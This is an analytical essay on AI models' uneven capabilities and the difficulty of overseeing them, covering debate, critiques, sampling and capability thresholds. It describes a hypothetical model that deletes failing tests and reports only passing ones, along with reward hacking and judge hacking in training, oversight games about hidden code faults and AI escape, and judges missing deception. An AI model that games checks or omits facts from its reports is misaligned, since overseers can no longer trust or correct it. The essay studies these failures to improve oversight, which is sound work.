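The checker had a clear advantage only on the hardest mathematics, which is some evidence against the view that progress in mathematics depends on verifiable rewards. But each run took about three hours on one machine, and the best models get far more training. A checker may matter most once the easy gains have been made, because a reward model that recognises a good solution to a school problem may not be able to tell a valid research proof from one that only looks valid. The AIME scores give some support to this explanation.

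The results for open-ended requests fit the leading explanation better. Another model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts but scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. More training on checked answers evidently doesn't develop every skill that open-ended work requires. However, these scores come from a model judge, and the reward model belonged to the same Skywork family that favoured machine-written essays in every debate. Part of the 61.2% could reflect biases that the judge and the reward model share, although the chat-trained model kept its lead on a second test that adjusted for length and formatting.

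### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or makes a model use existing ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with more attempts the untrained ones caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test, an untrained model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes correct answers more likely without adding new ways of reasoning.

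Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a small share of token choices accounts for most of the gain from training. They had an untrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained version's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", with no other changes, raised its rate to 13.2%. The untrained model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge, though a single early word can change the rest of a solution.

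Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at individual steps. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will get all five right in only 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it will succeed in 17%. For an even chance of solving the problem at least once, the model would need about 285 attempts at 30% per step but only four at 70%. Whether this counts as a new ability is largely a matter of definition, but the practical difference is large. Wang and colleagues also found that training made some individual skills worse.

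Models can learn more from checked answers if they are first given a few worked solutions. Cai and colleagues gave models solutions to problems at or just beyond their limits, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, averaged over five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. An automatic check is therefore of little use until a model has some way to reach a correct answer, and it often gets this from text it was trained on.

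### Rival explanations

The choice of training text may explain part of the unevenness. Metz points out that the internet contains plenty of code and mathematics but comparatively little about the physical world. He gives the example of chatbots that advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, although he needed to take his car there. People rarely write down that a car must be at the shop to be repaired. *DeepSeekMath* shows that the choice of text alone can have a large effect. Training a small model on the paper's mathematics collection raised the model's score on school word problems from 2.9% to 20.5%. The same amount of text consisting mostly or entirely of scientific papers left the score at about 3%.

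Companies may also put more effort into skills that customers will pay for. Anthropic's early emphasis on programming, when its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, is consistent with this. But programming is both profitable and easy to check, and companies don't publish what they spend on each skill, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Mathematics is a better test because few customers need a proof of a famous conjecture. The enormous progress there suggests that ease of checking matters more, although publicity gives companies another reason to spend money on mathematics.

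Some weaknesses may come from how models perceive and remember. A lack of checkable answers does not easily explain the clock result, because a program could generate any number of clocks with known times. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse than the average person on the visual puzzles that Morris and colleagues used. GPT-6 Astra did much better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept its reasoning between moves. There is much less evidence about memory over weeks of work than about memory within a single game.

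The gains may also look more uneven than they are, because researchers build more benchmarks for tasks that are easy to mark. They may miss progress on other tasks, while developers train their models to do well on the existing benchmarks. But tests with human judges, such as the Remote Labor Index, also show uneven gains. Agents were still failing most of its freelance projects in July 2026, when models were already solving open problems in mathematics.

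Finally, people's abilities are uneven too, and Morris and colleagues describe jaggedness as an inherently human-centred idea. By their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, even if that pattern looked odd by another standard. This helps explain why it seems strange that a system can prove theorems but misread a clock. It doesn't explain why models' mathematics improved so much faster than their summaries, since human abilities hardly changed in that time.

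### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, so experiments could separate them:

- Train a model on a task with an automatic check but no commercial value and almost no existing text. Rapid progress would support checkability. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close, because their models practised unfamiliar algebraic rules and then solved longer problems that had been out of reach.
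- Train a model on millions of computer-generated clocks. If it soon read all kinds of dials as well as people, earlier developers had probably neglected the task. If progress stalled, weak perception would be the better explanation.
- Have people blindly judge a random sample of real work from many occupations with each new model. If the unevenness largely disappeared, the choice of benchmarks had created it.
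- Compare spending with progress on valuable work that no program can check. If extra money made such work improve as fast as programming, checkability would matter less than it seems.

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may make models' abilities more uneven, but they don't test this. A developer could test it by measuring a model's abilities before and after that stage of training. At present, only their developers can do this for the leading models, and the published experiments use much smaller ones.

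### Can learned graders close the gap?

Reward models already let developers train on work that no program can check, and Yin and colleagues show that this can produce large gains as scored by model judges. Developers can also combine reward models with program checks. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs code, matches exact answers where they exist and uses reward models for free-form responses.

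It is less clear that these gains satisfy people. The AI judges tested on the Remote Labor Index were far more lenient than the human evaluators. A model trained to score well with such a judge could get better at producing work that looks finished without satisfying more clients.

Summaries may be easier to grade than most open-ended work, because a grader could count how many of the main arguments a summary covers and deduct points for repetition and unsupported claims. Altemeyer and colleagues' model judge already counts covered points, and its counts agree fairly closely with those of human annotators. Someone would still have to list the arguments in each training debate, and a model trained this way would not be rewarded for including any that the list missed. Researchers could test the approach by training a model with such a grader and asking people who have read all the arguments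 to compare its summaries blindly with human ones.

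## What does an uneven profile mean for human oversight?

An uneven profile makes AI systems harder to supervise. People may have to approve proofs or programs they couldn't have written. They may also rely on a model's own summary of the work, although summarising is one of models' weaker skills. In experiments, AI reviewers miss many mistakes and are especially bad at noticing missing information. Having models debate or criticise each other's work helps in some tests, but the gains are mostly modest.

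### Checking work one could not produce

Checking an answer is easier than producing it when the answer contains the evidence that it is right. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that they are 89 and 97. AI work varies in how easily it can be checked this way.

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a person who could never have found the proof only has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. That judgement still takes skill. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark for which models translated problems into Lean. An automatic filter that checked whether the translations kept the original meaning rejected most of those that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors.

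A program with tests is harder to judge, because the tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The reviewer needs to know enough about the program's users to notice what the tests leave out, even if the reviewer couldn't write the program.

A summary of a long debate is even harder to check, because finding an omission can mean reading the whole debate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

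People often judge work they couldn't produce themselves. A mayor who can't design a bridge can hire an engineer with a good record and ask another engineer to check the plans. These methods can work for AI too, but an uneven profile makes a good record less informative, because success in programming is weak evidence that a model summarises well. A second opinion can also take a lot of work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a research paper in mathematics may not be much easier than writing it, unless the paper comes with a formal proof.

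### Reports that leave things out

Most supervisors couldn't read everything an AI agent does in a long project, so they may read a model's summary instead. If the summary is poor, they can miss errors in the rest of the work. Suppose a model writes a program, deletes two tests that the program failed, and reports only that the program passes every test. The report is true, but it omits the deleted tests, so the supervisor approves a faulty program.

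Some of the best measurements of this problem come from medical notes, although these summarise conversations rather than AI work. AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. In audits of these notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, according to *One note in three* (2026).

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether model judges could find such errors. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound version and a version with one fact removed, added or altered. The judges could compare each note with a transcript of the consultation. They were scored on how reliably they rated the flawed version lower, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed.

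A model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 notes left out something important, the model would catch 74 of them, miss 126 and wrongly flag about 50 complete notes. This is useful as an extra check, but a doctor couldn't assume that an unflagged note was complete.

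People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. These results are a good argument for human review, but a doctor correcting a note usually took part in the consultation and can check the note against memory, which a supervisor who knows an agent's work only from a report can't do.

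### How many mistakes do reviewers find?

Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. Of the 11 systems tested, GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the weakest found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions, including the removal of a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion.

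Using several reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Three reviewers who each find 60% of errors will together miss 6.4% (0.4³) if their misses are independent, but 40% if they all miss the same ones. Litvak's systems overlapped only partly in the errors they missed, which is why combining them helped so much.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that passed three reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex before a specialised checking tool, OSVerify, found an error that broke it. OSVerify also found that each of eleven OpenAI preprints contained a significant mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. These are case studies by the tool's developers, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

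Polished writing can also mislead an automated reviewer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader gave too much credit to proofs with an impressive structure and technical vocabulary, without checking that key conditions held. It made the most grading errors on proofs by OpenAI's o3, the model the grader was built on.

False alarms matter because someone has to read them. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers, but Litvak didn't measure how many were valid. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. An editor can use a tool with those error rates to decide where to look, but a report with no flags is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

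Supervisors can't save time by checking only the hard parts. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that were easy for people also tended to be easy for models. But larger models with more training to follow instructions still had no range of easy questions that people could safely trust them to answer. Those models are long out of date, but models' poor clock reading in the 2026 AI Index suggests the problem hadn't disappeared.

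### When output outgrows review

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap by giving supervisors better tools, or widen it by producing more work to oversee. At the company that tried to double its programming output, for example, the number of code changes that no person reviewed rose about sixfold.

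*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people were also commenting less on the code they did review in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but they would also comment less if the code had improved or if automatic tools had already caught the minor faults.

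One response is to check a random sample. Suppose agents make 10,000 code changes, 100 of which contain a serious fault, and engineers thoroughly examine 500. They should find about five faults, and could estimate that between 0.3% and 2.3% of all changes are faulty. But about 95 faults would remain in the code. Sampling is therefore useful for monitoring overall quality, but it would probably miss a rare fault that could cause a disaster.

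Sampling can also measure how accurate the reviewers are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests rechecking a random sample of the judgements that people and AI agents make about whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. This would show how often each group is wrong, and whether the agents are already more accurate than people.

Another response is staged approval, in which people approve the plan and machines check the details against it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that people should review the decisions and specifications behind a program, which are short, stable and far fewer than the code changes. It also argues that people should keep authority over those decisions even if an agent can predict the consequences better, because a project's owners must answer for the costs and risks.

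A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests why written decisions help. Claude found all five textbook bugs in a set of short programs every time. When a bug broke a convention that the code didn't mention, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one example, a program calculated insurance premiums using a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. A specification that stated the rule would give the reviewer something to check the code against. But if the specification left out the rule, staged approval would miss the bug too.

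Automated reviewers can greatly increase the amount of checking. Human reviewers never had time to examine everything closely, and GPT-5.5's reviews cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper. But people may stop forming their own opinions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a study in which four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but if every supervisor relies on the same critique, four approvals may provide little more evidence than one.

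### Safety thresholds and claims of inability

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold is a level of ability in a dangerous area, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. If a model is below the threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe in that area because it couldn't do serious harm even if someone asked it to.

When a model's abilities are uneven, a claim about each ability needs its own evidence. Suppose a developer's tests put one model above the threshold for cyber attacks, just below the threshold for biology and far below the threshold for automating AI research. The low score for AI research would not reduce the concern about biology, and an average of the three scores would hide the high score for cyber attacks, which requires immediate action. The developer would need strong safeguards for cyber attacks,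 frequent retesting in biology and separate evidence for any claim about AI research.

An argument from inability can also fail quickly. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, each needing a different skill, and a model has a 90% chance of success at four of them but only 5% at the last. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project is about 3%. If the next version also reaches 90% on the last step, the chance rises to 59%. A person or another AI system could also supply the missing skill. The argument therefore applies only to the version, tools and human help that the developer tested.

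Models that rank highly in one field tend to rank highly in others, so a jump in one area is a good reason to retest the rest. But the jump can't replace those tests, because a model's rank among other models doesn't show whether it is above or below a threshold.

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a model's exceptional strengths and its floor, the general level of ability below which it rarely falls. They argue that a rising floor makes new dangerous strengths more likely, and that catastrophic actions usually require several skills together. They also want users to have access to profiles of a model's strengths and weaknesses, since users may otherwise assume a model that excels at one task is competent at everything.

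Morris and colleagues see arguments on both sides about whether unevenness is dangerous. A model with a serious weakness may depend on people to complete a complex plan, which would make a loss of control less likely. But a model that is excellent at programming and poor at understanding context could cause an accident by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call for research on which effect matters more in practice.

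Their single-number jaggedness index would be a poor basis for a threshold, and the full profile is much more useful for safety decisions. A model two standard deviations above people at cyber attacks and two below them at factual accuracy has the same index, 2, as a model with the opposite profile, but the two need different safeguards. The index can also fall while a model becomes more dangerous, if its weak skills catch up with its strong ones.

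### Debate

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. One method is debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people correct their judgments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments involved 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be the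 false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The participants started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate corrected some of those mistakes but left people only moderately better than a coin toss. The final scores with debate and with one adviser were nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with about 100 people per experiment. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not raise it further.

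Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a company can't assume that a debate format that helps people will also work with a cheaper model as the judge.

Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In ordinary training, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a higher score without doing the task better.

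In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when training used the judge alone and 77.3% when it used the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The improvement of two percentage points is small, but the judge also stayed reliable for much longer. That matters more for work without an answer key, where developers can't easily tell when to stop training. The critiques had to be short, because in early trials without a word limit the critic won almost every time. Short critiques may leave too little room to explain a complicated error.

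### Written critiques

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge the answer. They tested five pairings of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings, but showed no benefit in the other two. A single critique gave most of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

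The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

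Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong answers, while rejections of correct answers increased little. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. If a critique names a specific argument missing from a summary, the reader can look for it, which could make omissions much easier to check.

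### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the system under supervision becomes more capable. They had models play four games and gave each model Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

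P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. But skill at a game doesn't always rise in step with general ability, so the same gap in general ability can matter more in one game than in another.

Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

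| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. Debate looks best, but guessing between two sides would also be right about half the time. These results come from simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't predict how often real oversight would fail. They are better evidence that the outcome depends heavily on the task, so an overseer who judges debates well may not be able to find faults in code.

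An overseer's own ability may also matter more than its lead over the system it oversees. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with 12 combinations of solver and judge. Judges that were better at recognising correct answers at the start were less likely to accept wrong ones later (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead over the solver was only −0.30, and the data did not rule out zero. But 12 combinations were too few to tell the two explanations apart. In all but one, the judge was also at least as large as the solver, whereas the main worry about future systems is that the overseer will be weaker.

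Formal checks may be more reliable than a model's judgement as AI systems improve. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested 16 pairings of judges and agents, using models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Model judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents became more capable, while the accuracy of a method based on formal verification stayed above 90%. However, someone has to state precisely what such a method should check, and nobody has a precise definition of a summary that includes everything important.
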